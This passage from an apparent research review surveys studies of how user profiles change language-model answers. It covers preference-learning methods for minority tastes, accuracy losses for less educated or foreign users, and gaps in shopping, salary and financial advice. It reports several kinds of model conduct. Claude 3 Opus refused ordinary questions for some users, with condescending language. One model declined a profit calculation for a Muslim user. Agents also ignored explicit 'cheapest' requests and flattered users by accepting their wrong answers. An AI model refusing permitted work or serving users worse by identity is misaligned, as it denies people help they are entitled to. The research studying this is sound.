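| VPL | 86.71% | 50.33% | 81.25% | 77.18% | 30.91% | 70.24% |
| GPO | 88.82% | 34.00% | 80.60% | 78.22% | 33.73% | 71.55% |
| P-RLHF | 89.29% | 70.33% | 86.45% | 78.40% | 69.67% | 77.09% |
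| Penalty for unequal results | 90.06% | 71.33% | 87.25% | 78.98% | 69.13% | 77.50% |
| Reweighting | 90.12% | 73.33% | 87.60% | 76.38% | 72.73% | 75.83% |
| PAFO | 91.06% | 75.00% | 88.65% | 78.72% | 74.47% | 78.08% |

On Personal-LLM, GPO raised accuracy for the majority by about one percentage point and cut it for the minority by almost 23, to 34%, which is far below chance. It got 16 more of the majority's 1,700 test comparisons right and 68 more of the minority's 300 wrong. Overall accuracy also fell, so the average would have shown that there was a problem but not which group it affected.

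P-RLHF, trained on the same data, raised minority accuracy by almost 14 points and majority accuracy by more than one point. On DSP, it more than doubled minority accuracy, while majority accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Whether personalisation helped or harmed the minority therefore depended on the method.

How well GPO served unusual tastes also depended on the set-up. It was the best method for the unusual user in Dong and colleagues' experiment and the worst for the minority in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Dong and colleagues trained on up to 100,000 comparisons from Personal-LLM, and Zhao and colleagues on 2,000. GPO has to learn from other users how to use a new user's examples, so it may need the larger dataset. The studies also used different base models and simulated users, and neither isolates the cause of the difference.

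### Training specialists and merging them

PAFO, the method Zhao and colleagues propose, starts with a P-RLHF model trained on all users' choices. Because most of those choices come from the majority, this model serves as the majority specialist. The developer then trains a copy of it further on minority users only, which produces a minority specialist. On Personal-LLM, the minority specialist reached 86.67% for the minority but fell to 74.47% for the majority. On DSP, it reached 82.73% for the minority and 49.41% for the majority.

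Using both specialists would require knowing each user's group, and a deployed system usually lacks that information. PAFO therefore distils them into one model, a "student" trained to reproduce their judgements. For each comparison, the student's target is the probability that the specialist for the user's group gives to the user's choice. The student also learns from the choices themselves through the Bradley–Terry loss. Its inputs include each user's embedding and some past choices but no group label, so the developer needs the labels only during training.

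One DSP test case pairs a request for three things a person needs for a successful job hunt with a simulated user who prefers literary answers. The P-RLHF model scored a rhyming answer 3.77 points below a plain one, which implies a 2% chance that this user would prefer the rhyming answer. PAFO scored the rhyming answer 0.66 points above the plain one, which implies a 66% chance.

PAFO was more accurate than P-RLHF for both groups on both datasets, and its results varied less from user to user. On Personal-LLM, it reached 75.00% accuracy for the minority and 91.06% for the majority. The minority still ended 16 percentage points below the majority, and the student achieved less than a third of the specialist's improvement for that group. PAFO's lead over simpler methods is also small. For the Personal-LLM minority, it beat reweighting by five comparisons out of 300.

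Reweighting gives each minority comparison a weight of 1.1 to 1.3 instead of 1 in these experiments. It raised both groups' accuracy on Personal-LLM, but on DSP, compared with P-RLHF, it raised the minority's by three points and lowered the majority's by two. The model has one set of parameters and only partial evidence of who is asking, so when that evidence doesn't distinguish two users, giving one more weight changes the scores for both. PAFO counters this by giving majority comparisons a target from a model that already serves the majority well.

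Reweighting on DSP raised overall accuracy by four points compared with the pooled model, but accuracy for the majority group fell by more than two points.

### Does the minority's gain cost anyone else?

Gârbacea argues that nobody loses from personalisation, because a model that adjusts its formality, technical depth and level of detail to each user doesn't have to choose one setting for everybody. People who are unusual in several of these respects have the most to gain, because a pooled model fails them on each.

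The argument holds if the model can tell users apart and has learned what each of them prefers. P-RLHF came close to this. It left no user worse off in Dong and colleagues' test, raised both groups' accuracy on Zhao and colleagues' version of Personal-LLM, and reduced the majority's accuracy only slightly on DSP. PAFO did better still. With GPO, the minority lost heavily in one study and a user with common tastes lost heavily in the other. Separate models also left two users slightly worse off. Personalisation can therefore benefit a minority with almost no loss to others, but some methods do not achieve this.

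Most of the preference data behind these results are synthetic. Personal-LLM simulates users with reward models or mixtures of them, and DSP assigns each user a favourite style. Such users never change their minds, and the researchers decide how rare each taste is. Comparable data from real people are scarce. According to *PEARL* (2026), PRISM is still the only public dataset in which each person rates several models' answers to the same prompt on a numerical scale and also describes their preferences in a survey. It covers 1,500 people in 75 countries.

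Results from PRISM are less dramatic. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorted users into groups with between 18 and 930 samples each. Its personalised reward model was right 65.3% of the time over all samples and 65.2% when each group counted equally. Small groups as a whole therefore did about as well as large ones, though individual groups could still have done badly. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited 530 of the original PRISM participants back to talk to models trained on their earlier ratings. Participants rated a model personalised with P-RLHF 1.5 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings.

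### Predicting the views of rare groups

When an assistant has only a stated attribute and no record of the user's choices, it must rely on what the language model has already learned about people with that attribute. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of that knowledge in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They had it estimate what share of a demographic group would judge a chatbot conversation unsafe, then compared the estimates with how members of the group rated the conversations. The model's error rose steadily as the groups became more specific, for example from college-educated people to college-educated black women. Across racial groups, the error generally rose as the group's share of the population fell.

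Language models may have been trained on less text by and about such groups, or on more stereotypes of them. Small samples could also explain part of the increase, since each conversation had just over 100 raters and a narrow group may contain only a handful of them. If a group is evenly split and ten members rate a conversation, chance alone adds 0.025 to the average squared error, ten times as much as with 100 raters. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) found a similar pattern when models predicted votes. Dividing racial groups further by gender, age or education raised the worst group's error from 0.05–0.14 to 0.10–0.23, but much of the rise came from the smaller samples.

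Rarity doesn't always make predictions worse. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with individual people's judgements in three datasets. None of its 21 tests showed a reliable difference in error between demographic groups after correction for the number of tests. The largest difference was in a dataset where the model disagreed with black raters 38% of the time and with raters from other ethnic groups 23–30% of the time.

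## Do assistants answer less accurately once they know who is asking?

A science exam question has the same right answer whoever asks it, so if a model answers correctly without a description of the user and incorrectly with one, the description has made the answer worse. Researchers have looked for this effect with exam questions, arithmetic, programming tasks and tests of emotional understanding, usually by putting an invented description of a user in the prompt. Some models from 2024 became much less accurate for some users. Tests on models from 2025 and 2026 have found smaller gains and losses, though several of these tests report only averages.

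Some of these studies compare groups only with one another and don't test the model without a user profile, so they can show that accuracy differs between groups but not whether personalisation lowered it for any of them.

### Biographies in front of exam questions

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) put a short biography of the user before each question and compared the results with those for the question alone. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B. All three date from the first half of 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

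The test used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA that target common misconceptions. GPT-4 wrote many of the biographies. The researchers asked it for a first-person paragraph by someone "very educated" or "very uneducated", and added "and speaks poor English" for non-native speakers. For educated users from the United States, Iran and China, they adapted real biographies of doctoral students and changed the names.

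On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when they were given no biography. On SciQ, Claude was clearly less accurate for less educated users, while GPT-4's losses were too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy fell most for the user who was both less educated and a non-native speaker.

To isolate the effect of education, the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar wording. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

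| Model and question set | No biography | US, high education | Iran, high education | US, low education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
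| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

Claude's results on SciQ show how disadvantages can combine. Compared with its accuracy for the educated American, Claude was slightly more accurate for the educated Iranian and 2.4 points less accurate for the less educated American. If these differences added up, Claude would have scored about 92% for the less educated Iranian. It scored 69%, a loss of 26 points against the baseline. Auditing education and nationality separately would have underestimated this loss.

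Llama doesn't fit this pattern. On SciQ, it lost more accuracy for the educated American than for the less educated one. On TruthfulQA, it was more accurate with any of the four biographies than without one, and it gained most for the less educated Iranian. GPT-4 showed no reliable differences in this experiment, but its accuracy on SciQ fell by two to three points with each of six other biographies of less educated users from the United States, Iran and China.

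In one of the experiments with educated users, the average hid losses for Iranian users. Claude's TruthfulQA score rose 2.5 points for an American man and about three to four points for a Chinese woman and man, but fell 2.4 points for an Iranian man and 5.8 for an Iranian woman. The average across all six users, weighted equally, was 78.4%, slightly above the 78.2% Claude scored without a biography.

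### Refusals and condescension

Accuracy here is the share of all questions answered correctly, so a refusal lowers the score as much as a wrong answer. Claude refused 10.9% of questions for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it had no biography. It refused 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for educated foreign users, so the rise appeared only for users who were both less educated and foreign. GPT-4 and Llama refused fewer than 2% of questions for every group, and no more often with a biography than without one.

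An earlier version of the paper, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), reports that Claude often declined to answer less educated users but gave other users the correct answer to the same question. In one such refusal, Claude told a user that the terminology "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

The researchers also read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% of its refusals to educated users and of the other models' refusals. Some refusals imitated broken English or a rural accent. Claude also withheld answers from less educated users from Iran or Russia on topics including nuclear power, anatomy, women's health, drugs, Judaism and the 11 September 2001 attacks.

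Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biographies of "very uneducated" people could exaggerate stereotypes. The experiment shows that a biography could reduce accuracy, but it did not measure how often this happened to real users of these models.

### Differences between identities and losses from identity

In *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) gave models a single identity for the user instead of a whole biography. They used 31 identities covering religion, race, gender, age, politics, disability and sexuality. They put each one in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, which read "You are a helpful assistant. I am", followed by the identity. With other wordings, models sometimes answered as if the identity were their own.

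The tests of usefulness covered school subjects, arithmetic and programming. The tests of safety used requests that a model should refuse. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, date from 2023 and 2024. For a single test, the paper's measure of "personalization bias" is the standard deviation of the scores across identities:

bias = √(average over identities of (score for the identity − mean score)²)

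The bias measure compares groups with one another. If a model scored 80% without an identity and 60% with each of the 31 identities, the bias would be zero even though every group had lost 20 points. A model that helped every group, but by different amounts, would have a positive bias. The measure can also combine safety and usefulness, so it may include justified differences, such as greater caution about adult content when the user is a minor.

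The same paper also reports results without any identity, and comparing against these does show gains and losses. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral became less accurate with every identity, and Llama 3.1 70B with most of them, while GPT-4o became more accurate. In one example, a model calculated the profit on a renovated house when given no identity. When told the user was Muslim, it declined on the grounds that buying and reselling houses promotes illegal activities.

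Vijjini and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **Instructions in the prompt.** They told Llama 3.1 8B, in four different wordings, to treat users equally. The most effective wording said that reasoning and safety should not depend on the user's identity, and it reduced the bias from 3.53 to 1.84. These instructions often lowered accuracy overall, however, so some of the equality may have come from serving people worse.
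- **Further training.** They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Ordinary DPO reduced the bias of a version of Mistral 7B from 3.60 to 3.27. Adding random identities to the training prompts reduced it to 3.17, so most of the improvement came from training that had nothing to do with identity.

### Emotional reasoning with a remembered profile

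*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on whether a remembered user profile changes how well they understand other people's emotions. The researchers used a standard test of 42 short scenarios about third parties, with answers validated by experts. They removed nine questions after human annotators checked whether the right answer might depend on the background of the person answering. Each of the remaining 33 questions is worth about three percentage points in the no-profile baseline.

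The researchers wrote an "advantaged" and a "disadvantaged" version of each of 30 base profiles, varying demographics, family background, social connections and personal assets. One advantaged profile describes a white male historian with an endowed chair at an Ivy League university, whose parents were professors at Stanford. The disadvantaged version describes a black woman who teaches at three community colleges, grew up with a single mother who worked nights as a hospital janitor, and sells plasma to pay for research materials.

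Six models scored 1.3 to 5.2 points higher on understanding the scenarios when the user was advantaged, while Qwen2.5 7B scored higher when the user was disadvantaged. The table also includes GPT-OSS 20B, whose score rose with both kinds of profile.

| Model | Accuracy with no profile | Gain, advantaged users | Gain, disadvantaged users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | −10.8 points | −13.5 points |
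| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.9% | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | −3.2 | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | −19.9 | −22.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.8% | −14.4 | −16.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | −2.6 | −7.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | −5.0 | +1.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | +6.3 | +5.9 |

In the first six models, accuracy fell for both advantaged and disadvantaged users. For Llama 3.2 90B, the loss common to both groups was about seven times the gap between them.

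Eight models showed no reliable gap: GPT-OSS 20B, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, Command R, Ministral 8B, Qwen3 4B and two versions of Phi-4. This list depends partly on which questions are included. In the appendix scores for all 42 questions, Ministral and Command R favour advantaged users, while Llama 3.1 405B shows no reliable gap. Both Claude Sonnet models, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.2 90B and Llama 4 Maverick favour advantaged users in both sets of results.

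A fall in accuracy may have little to do with who the user is. In a further experiment, the researchers put unrelated questions or conversations before each scenario. Accuracy fell by 16 to 25 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-OSS 20B, although profiles had barely affected Claude and had helped GPT-OSS. Even unrelated text can therefore make answers worse. Users with a stored profile would still get less accurate answers, but removing the demographic details might not fix this. The gap between matched profiles is better evidence that identity matters. Fang and colleagues found that differences in tone, readability or length did not explain that gap.

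The profiles change so many details at once that they can't show which ones matter. A second experiment varied only age, gender, religion and race, in 81 combinations. It compared groups with a reference user, a white Christian man aged 35 to 64, rather than with the no-profile baseline. Mistral Large 2 was six points less accurate for Muslim users. For non-binary users, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost two points more accurate and Qwen3 4B was almost three points less accurate. No group got less accurate answers from every model.

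Adding single statements about income, education or disability to ten profiles made no detectable difference in any of the three models the researchers tested this way. One of them, Llama 4 Maverick, had shown one of the largest gaps between the full profiles, so its gap probably doesn't come from a single fact about wealth or schooling.

The models' recommendations for what a distressed user should do were scored using experts' rankings of the possible responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning gave worse recommendations to women and non-binary people than to men, while Qwen3 4B with reasoning switched on showed the opposite pattern.

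### Other tests of accuracy, including newer models

Accuracy is easy to check in programming, because a program either passes its tests or fails. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) compared a neutral prompt with prompts describing 18 developers who differed in nationality, gender and experience. With a description, the share of problems Gemini 2.5 Pro solved fell by 1.54 percentage points on average, and by 3.6% for the worst-affected developer. GPT-OSS-120B, however, improved for all 18, by 3.4–5.7%.

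Wang and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that user profiles reduced accuracy on arithmetic, common-sense and general-knowledge questions by up to 4.3%. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) used small language models as learners and larger ones as their teachers. Learners with a personalised teacher ended up 10.5% less accurate on average than those with a standard one. Both studies include a baseline without personalisation, so they show a loss, but they report only averages over users, which don't show whether any group lost more.

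*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) found almost no difference in accuracy between identities on general-knowledge questions. Of 720 comparisons between pairs of identities, only five showed a statistically significant difference, and two remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Each comparison used 100 questions, too few to detect a difference of one or two percentage points. The prompts also assigned the identity to the model rather than to the user.

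The same researchers then had users state their sex and ask whether their own answer to a question was correct. Wherever there was a significant difference between the sexes, the model accepted women's answers more often than men's, including wrong answers. A woman who is told that her wrong answer is right doesn't get the correction she asked for. Because the tests compare women with men, they show a gap between the sexes but not that stating one's sex makes the model less accurate.

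None of these studies reports results for less educated foreign users, the group for whom Claude 3 Opus did worst, so it is uncertain whether current models still fail them.

### Useful options that answers leave out

A request for advice may have many good answers, but researchers can check whether a reply leaves out options that would have helped. Wang and colleagues did this for 100 open-ended questions and 50 invented users. They collected all the options the models suggested, and a language model judged which would be useful to each user. Human reviewers agreed with about 84% of a sample of these judgements.

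GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the options that were useful to a given user when it had no profile, but only 34% when it had one. The share fell for all 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it dropped from 86% to 40%. These headline results are averages over users, so they show that profiles narrowed the advice, but not whether they narrowed it more for some groups than for others.

A shorter list may still be a good answer. Annotators rated the replies' usefulness at an average of 4.6 out of 5 without a profile and 4.5 with one. But readers may not notice what a reply leaves out.

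The evidence about groups comes from a case study of one question about common kinds of side income. For each of 42 options, the researchers compared how often users with and without a given attribute received it. They used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely such a difference would be by chance in a small sample. Users aged 22 or under mostly got suggestions such as online surveys and small digital tasks, and professional work was often missing. Women got more suggestions such as selling crafts and fewer higher-paid career options. Users in poor health were less likely to see consulting and other better-paid work.

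These tests compare groups with one another. On the same question, 18 of 20 users received fewer options with a profile than without one, but that result is about individuals, not groups. The group differences also include options that might not have suited the user. A teenager, for example, may have no expertise to sell as a consultant. With 42 options compared for each attribute, a few differences could be due to chance. When different advice about money amounts to a harm is a separate question.

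The researchers had the model first consider whether it needed the personal information. With both a profile and memory, Claude Haiku 4.5 then largely stopped mentioning irrelevant personal details, but it still left out most of the same options. The share of useful options it mentioned rose only from 31% to 39%, compared with 83% when it had no personal information.

### When wording reveals the group

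Users may reveal their background through the way they write. In *Prompt Fairness* (2025), Zhong, Teku and Tandon had Llama 2 13B rewrite questions as if a white woman, a white man, a black woman or a black man had asked them. A second model, OpenThinker2-7B, then answered them by predicting from census data whether someone other than the asker earned more than $50,000 a year.

Accuracy was 75% for the black man's wording, 70% for both white users' wordings and 60% for the black woman's. The paper gives no accuracy for the original wording, so it can't show whether any of the rewritten versions lowered accuracy.

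The rewriting may have caused some of the errors. In one example, the black woman's version was a caricature in slang, followed by a long apology from Llama and a statement that it could not use stereotyped language. The second model received all of this text and gave the wrong answer.

Zhong and colleagues tried to make the answers more consistent in two ways. For the income questions, they took the majority answer across several rewordings. The largest difference between groups fell from 0.16 to about 0.09, on a measure where zero means that the groups receive the same mix of answers. For open-ended text, they neutralised the prompts, which reduced the largest difference from 0.28 to 0.22.

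Neutralising meant telling the rewriting model to rephrase a question as if "another person" had asked it, rather than a black woman. This removes a source of caricature from the experiment, but doesn't test what would happen if a system neutralised real people's messages. The measure also scores agreement between groups rather than accuracy, so a model that gave every group the same wrong answers would get a perfect score.

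In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied fluency in English using 190,911 versions of writing prompts derived from real users' requests. Across 34 open-weight models, answers to the least fluent prompts were substantially worse than answers to the most fluent. The models echoed a prompt's vocabulary and style of argument, but not its spelling mistakes. The study compared levels of fluency with each other. A baseline without information about the user is hard to construct here, because the words that make the request also reveal the user's background.

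Asking in another language doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on 433 engineering questions in both Persian and English. The difference in accuracy ranged from 0.2 points in favour of Persian to 2.5 in favour of English, with no reliable gap overall. But each model answered 14–20% of the questions correctly in only one of the two languages. The experiment varied the language of the question, so it is weak evidence of how the models would treat someone who wrote in English and mentioned being Iranian.

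### Possible causes

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that models may learn prejudice against non-native speakers from their training data. They also suspect training on people's ratings of answers, because raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their mistaken beliefs. This could teach a model to give less accurate answers to people who seem uneducated. Training might also encourage a model to withhold an answer that seems likely to mislead the user. The researchers did not test any of these explanations.

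Vijjini and colleagues examined when in training differences between identities emerge. In the two models for which they had the relevant versions, the spread in accuracy grew when developers trained the model to follow instructions, from 1.13 to 1.25 in one and from 1.54 to 2.21 in the other. Training on preferences then reduced it slightly. This is some evidence that preference training is not the main cause, but the identities did not include education or fluency. The researchers also caution that the spread may have been small at first only because the models did badly for everyone before they were trained to follow instructions.

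Another possible cause is distraction. Fang and colleagues used two language models to classify errors in the tested models' written reasoning, and human judges settled disagreements. When the user was disadvantaged, 71% of DeepSeek-R1's errors involved irrelevant use of the profile, compared with under 4% for GPT-OSS 20B, which had gained accuracy with profiles. But DeepSeek-R1's share was higher, at 93%, when the user was advantaged. Distraction may therefore better explain why profiles reduce accuracy in general than why disadvantaged users lose more.

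The researchers came closer to testing this explanation by training two small models to ignore irrelevant profiles. They used DPO on about 500 examples that had nothing to do with emotions. In Qwen3 1.7B, the gap in favour of advantaged users shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4. In Gemma 2 2B, the gap reversed, from 5.5 points in favour of advantaged users to 2.3 in favour of disadvantaged users. Both models became more accurate on the emotional scenarios when given a profile, but worse at following instructions. Their general-knowledge scores rose by almost seven points, so the training may have improved the models in ways unrelated to profiles.

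## When is different advice for different groups a harm?

Questions about what to cook, how to invest or what salary to ask for have no single correct answer. Two groups may get different advice because their needs differ, or because the model wrongly infers that they do. To call the difference a harm, an evaluator has to choose a measure, such as price, safety or fit with the user's request, and show which group does worse on it. The choice matters because a group can do worse on one measure and better on another.

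### Which kinds of tailoring people want

For *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed 1,200 Americans in spring 2025, with equal numbers of black women, black men, white women and white men. Each person read 20 requests from a set of 60 and marked the ones they would want a personalised answer to. The survey defined personalisation as customisation that the user hasn't asked for in the prompt, based on what the chatbot knows or has inferred (the definition appears in an earlier version of the paper, *Personalization in Practice*). For each request they marked, respondents also chose whether the chatbot should use their race, gender, age or something else, such as occupation.

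People most often wanted personalisation when asking what to make for dinner (66%) and how to describe their strengths and weaknesses in a job interview (63%). They wanted it least for two programming questions (21% each). By topic, they wanted it most for travel (57%) and employment (53%). Technology and law were close to 30%.

The paper's abstract suggests that people may want a chatbot to reflect their culture's food and values but not to recommend them different jobs. The survey supports the point about food better than the point about jobs, since employment questions were among those people most wanted personalised. They may have been thinking of their occupation or experience rather than their race or gender. When respondents wrote their own rules for a chatbot, 18% asked for personalisation on food and 11% on entertainment. They disagreed about work, with 22% wanting no personalisation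 on professional topics and 9% wanting it only on those topics.

Black respondents wanted answers based on race for 16.7% of requests, compared with 11.1% for white respondents. Women wanted answers based on gender for 23.0% of requests, compared with 19.9% for men. The groups that wanted more of this tailoring also worried more about it. The table shows average worry on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Respondents | Worry about generic answers | Worry about stereotyped answers |
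|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| White | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Women | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Men | 5.3 | 3.6 |

Wang, Beeghly and colleagues say personalisation can put people in a double bind, the philosopher Hirji's term for a choice in which every option contributes to a person's own oppression. If a black woman turns personalisation on, the chatbot may stereotype her, which the researchers describe as direct discrimination. If she turns it off, she gets answers designed for a default user who isn't like her, which they describe as indirect discrimination.

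The survey measures what people fear, so the researchers also had 800 people ask their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts 13 questions with personalisation switched on. ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people, and Ethiopian food to four. Both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women, but most differences between groups were too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini also suggested different credit cards and neighbourhoods to men and women. There is preliminary evidence that the men's cards had slightly higher annual fees and that their neighbourhoods were slightly richer. A higher fee may buy a better card, so it is unclear which sex was worse off.

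### Shopping agents that guess what a user can pay

Price differences are easy to measure, but they don't always show which group is worse off. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as shopping agents that search a catalogue and look up information about the user before making recommendations. In each of 325,000 trials, the agent picked five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes.

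The 32 invented users, all called Alex, covered every combination of two levels each of wealth, employment, health, life events and neighbourhood. Each wealthy user therefore had a low-income counterpart who matched in the other four respects. All users made the same requests, asking for any flight, the cheapest, the most comfortable or one under $200, and they never mentioned their income. In the main condition, the agent could look up the user's profile but didn't have to.

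Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every category with reliable results. The table shows how much more the average recommendation cost for wealthy users than for low-income users across all four kinds of request.

| Model | Flights | Health insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 |
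| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5 nano | $13 | $56 |

The experiment also included agents with no information about the user. Compared with these, agents given personal information recommended flights that cost an average of $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for low-income users. With equal numbers of each, the average price would rise by only $17, which hides most of the change for both groups. Recommended insurance cost $172 a month more for wealthy users and $14 a month less for low-income users, though the $14 difference could be due to chance.

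The wealthy users lost on price but may have gained on quality, because the agents offered them better cabins, more direct flights and insurance that covered more. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that a price gap alone doesn't show whether anyone is worse off, since richer people may prefer the more comfortable flight. The users had given the agent access to their data, but they hadn't asked it to match the price to their wealth.

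Requests for the cheapest flight are less ambiguous, because the user has stated the criterion. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to low-income users. By their own criterion, the wealthy users got much worse recommendations. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed cost against anything else. The gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, so models that generally favour expensive options for wealthy users may still mostly follow an explicit request.

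Hiding part of the user's profile narrowed the gaps only when that part was the financial information. Without it, every model's gap for flights fell to $17 or less. When the researchers hid employment instead, GPT-5.5's gap for insurance grew from $122 to $171 a month. Agents that had no profile but could read the user's ten emails still showed about a third of the original gap for flights. A user who leaves income out of a profile but connects an inbox may therefore get much the same treatment. OpenAI responded that the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026).

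### Salary advice for men and women

Advice about what to ask for in a job negotiation can also affect what people are paid. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent models 86,000 requests for help negotiating a job offer. They varied the candidate's sex and kept the qualifications, occupation and circumstances the same.

In the first experiment, candidates stated their sex and asked an open question. Men were advised to seek $2,408 more than women on average. In the second, which used 80,000 requests, only first names and pronouns signalled sex. Each of four models recommended a target salary and then ranked 25 terms of employment by how important they were to negotiate. All four gave men a higher target. The difference was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915.

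The models also ranked the other terms differently. An odds ratio above 1 means that a term had higher priority for women, and one below 1 means that it had higher priority for men. The ratio was 2.32 for remote or hybrid work and 2.26 for parental leave, compared with 0.61 for company shares and 0.63 for relocation help. To test whether this reflected traditional roles, the researchers asked 500 Americans to rate how strongly they associated each term with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more they associated a term with caregiving, the higher the models tended to rank it for women relative to men (a correlation of 0.71).

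Judged by salary, women got worse advice than men. The experiments don't include a candidate whose sex is unknown, so they can't show whether the models lowered the women's targets or raised the men's. They also don't show how people would act on the advice. Some men may also lose out on benefits other than salary. For example, a new father who would value parental leave is less likely to hear that he could negotiate it. Neither men nor women had asked for advice based on their sex, and the requests didn't mention children or a wish for flexible hours.

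Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has expressed no preference is statistical discrimination, even if the model correctly predicts what men and women tend to want. They add that preferences depend on circumstances, citing research in which the difference between the sexes shrank once people were reminded of the long-term cost to their pay. Different preferences are also a weaker defence of the salary targets than of the rankings, because wanting flexible hours doesn't explain why a woman should ask for less money for the same job.

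Advice based on an accurate prediction about a group can still harm some of its members. Suppose 60% of women want to put flexible hours first and 40% want to put pay first, with the proportions reversed for men. An assistant that tells everyone to put pay first is right for 40% of women and 60% of men. If it starts telling women to put flexible hours first, it becomes right for 60% of both. The overall average rises from 50% to 60%, women gain 20 points and men lose nothing, so an audit by sex would find no losers. But the women who want to put pay first, who all used to get the right advice, now get the wrong advice. The assistant could avoid this trade-off by asking each user what matters most to them.

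### Financial advice for invented Indian users

A model that doesn't know how much money someone has may guess from who they are. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) contains 31,734 answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to the same request for financial advice. The invented users varied by sex, age, education, employment and other attributes, and some profiles also included a district or caste. The profiles left out how much money the users had. GPT-4o estimated each user's wealth, monthly income and savings before the advice and after the user had followed it.

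The table compares 702 pairs of men and women who matched in every other respect. It adds wealth, income and savings together.

| Estimated resources, in rupees | Women | Men | Men higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before advice | 165,400 | 264,700 | 60% |
| Average after advice | 263,600 | 386,900 | 47% |
| Median before advice | 25,000 | 27,000 | 8% |
| Median after advice | 100,000 | 120,000 | 20% |

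The averages differ far more than the medians, which suggests that a few very high estimates for men account for much of the gap. About four-fifths of the average gap after the advice existed before it, so most of the gap comes from what GPT-4o assumed about the users rather than from its advice.

When the profiles included a district, the average gap after advice fell to 7.9%. Mahajan concludes that the model relies more on sex when it lacks geographical information. But every user with a district was 25, while the others were 18 to 70, and the gap was largest among the oldest. Among the 25-year-olds without a district, the medians after advice differed by only 6.7%. Age may therefore explain some or all of the fall.

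The advice itself also differed. In one pair, the model told the man to start investing monthly in a mutual fund and the woman to consider a recurring deposit or a post office savings scheme. A second model classified the differences between paired answers as biased in at least 94% of cases in every subgroup, and human reviewers agreed with 97% of the classifications they checked. Keyword counts suggest a milder difference. Shares and other risky assets appeared in 53% of answers to men and 49% of answers to women, a gap that could be due to chance, though in the much larger set with districts the figures were 43% and 34%.

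The caste experiment includes users whose caste was not stated, which provides a baseline. India's officially recognised disadvantaged categories include Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, and "General" covers people outside these categories. GPT-4o treated users with no stated caste much like General users. Its estimate of resources after advice was about 114,000 rupees lower for users from Scheduled Castes than for General users, and 113,000 rupees lower for users from Scheduled Tribes. Stating either of these disadvantaged categories therefore lowered the estimate compared with stating no caste.

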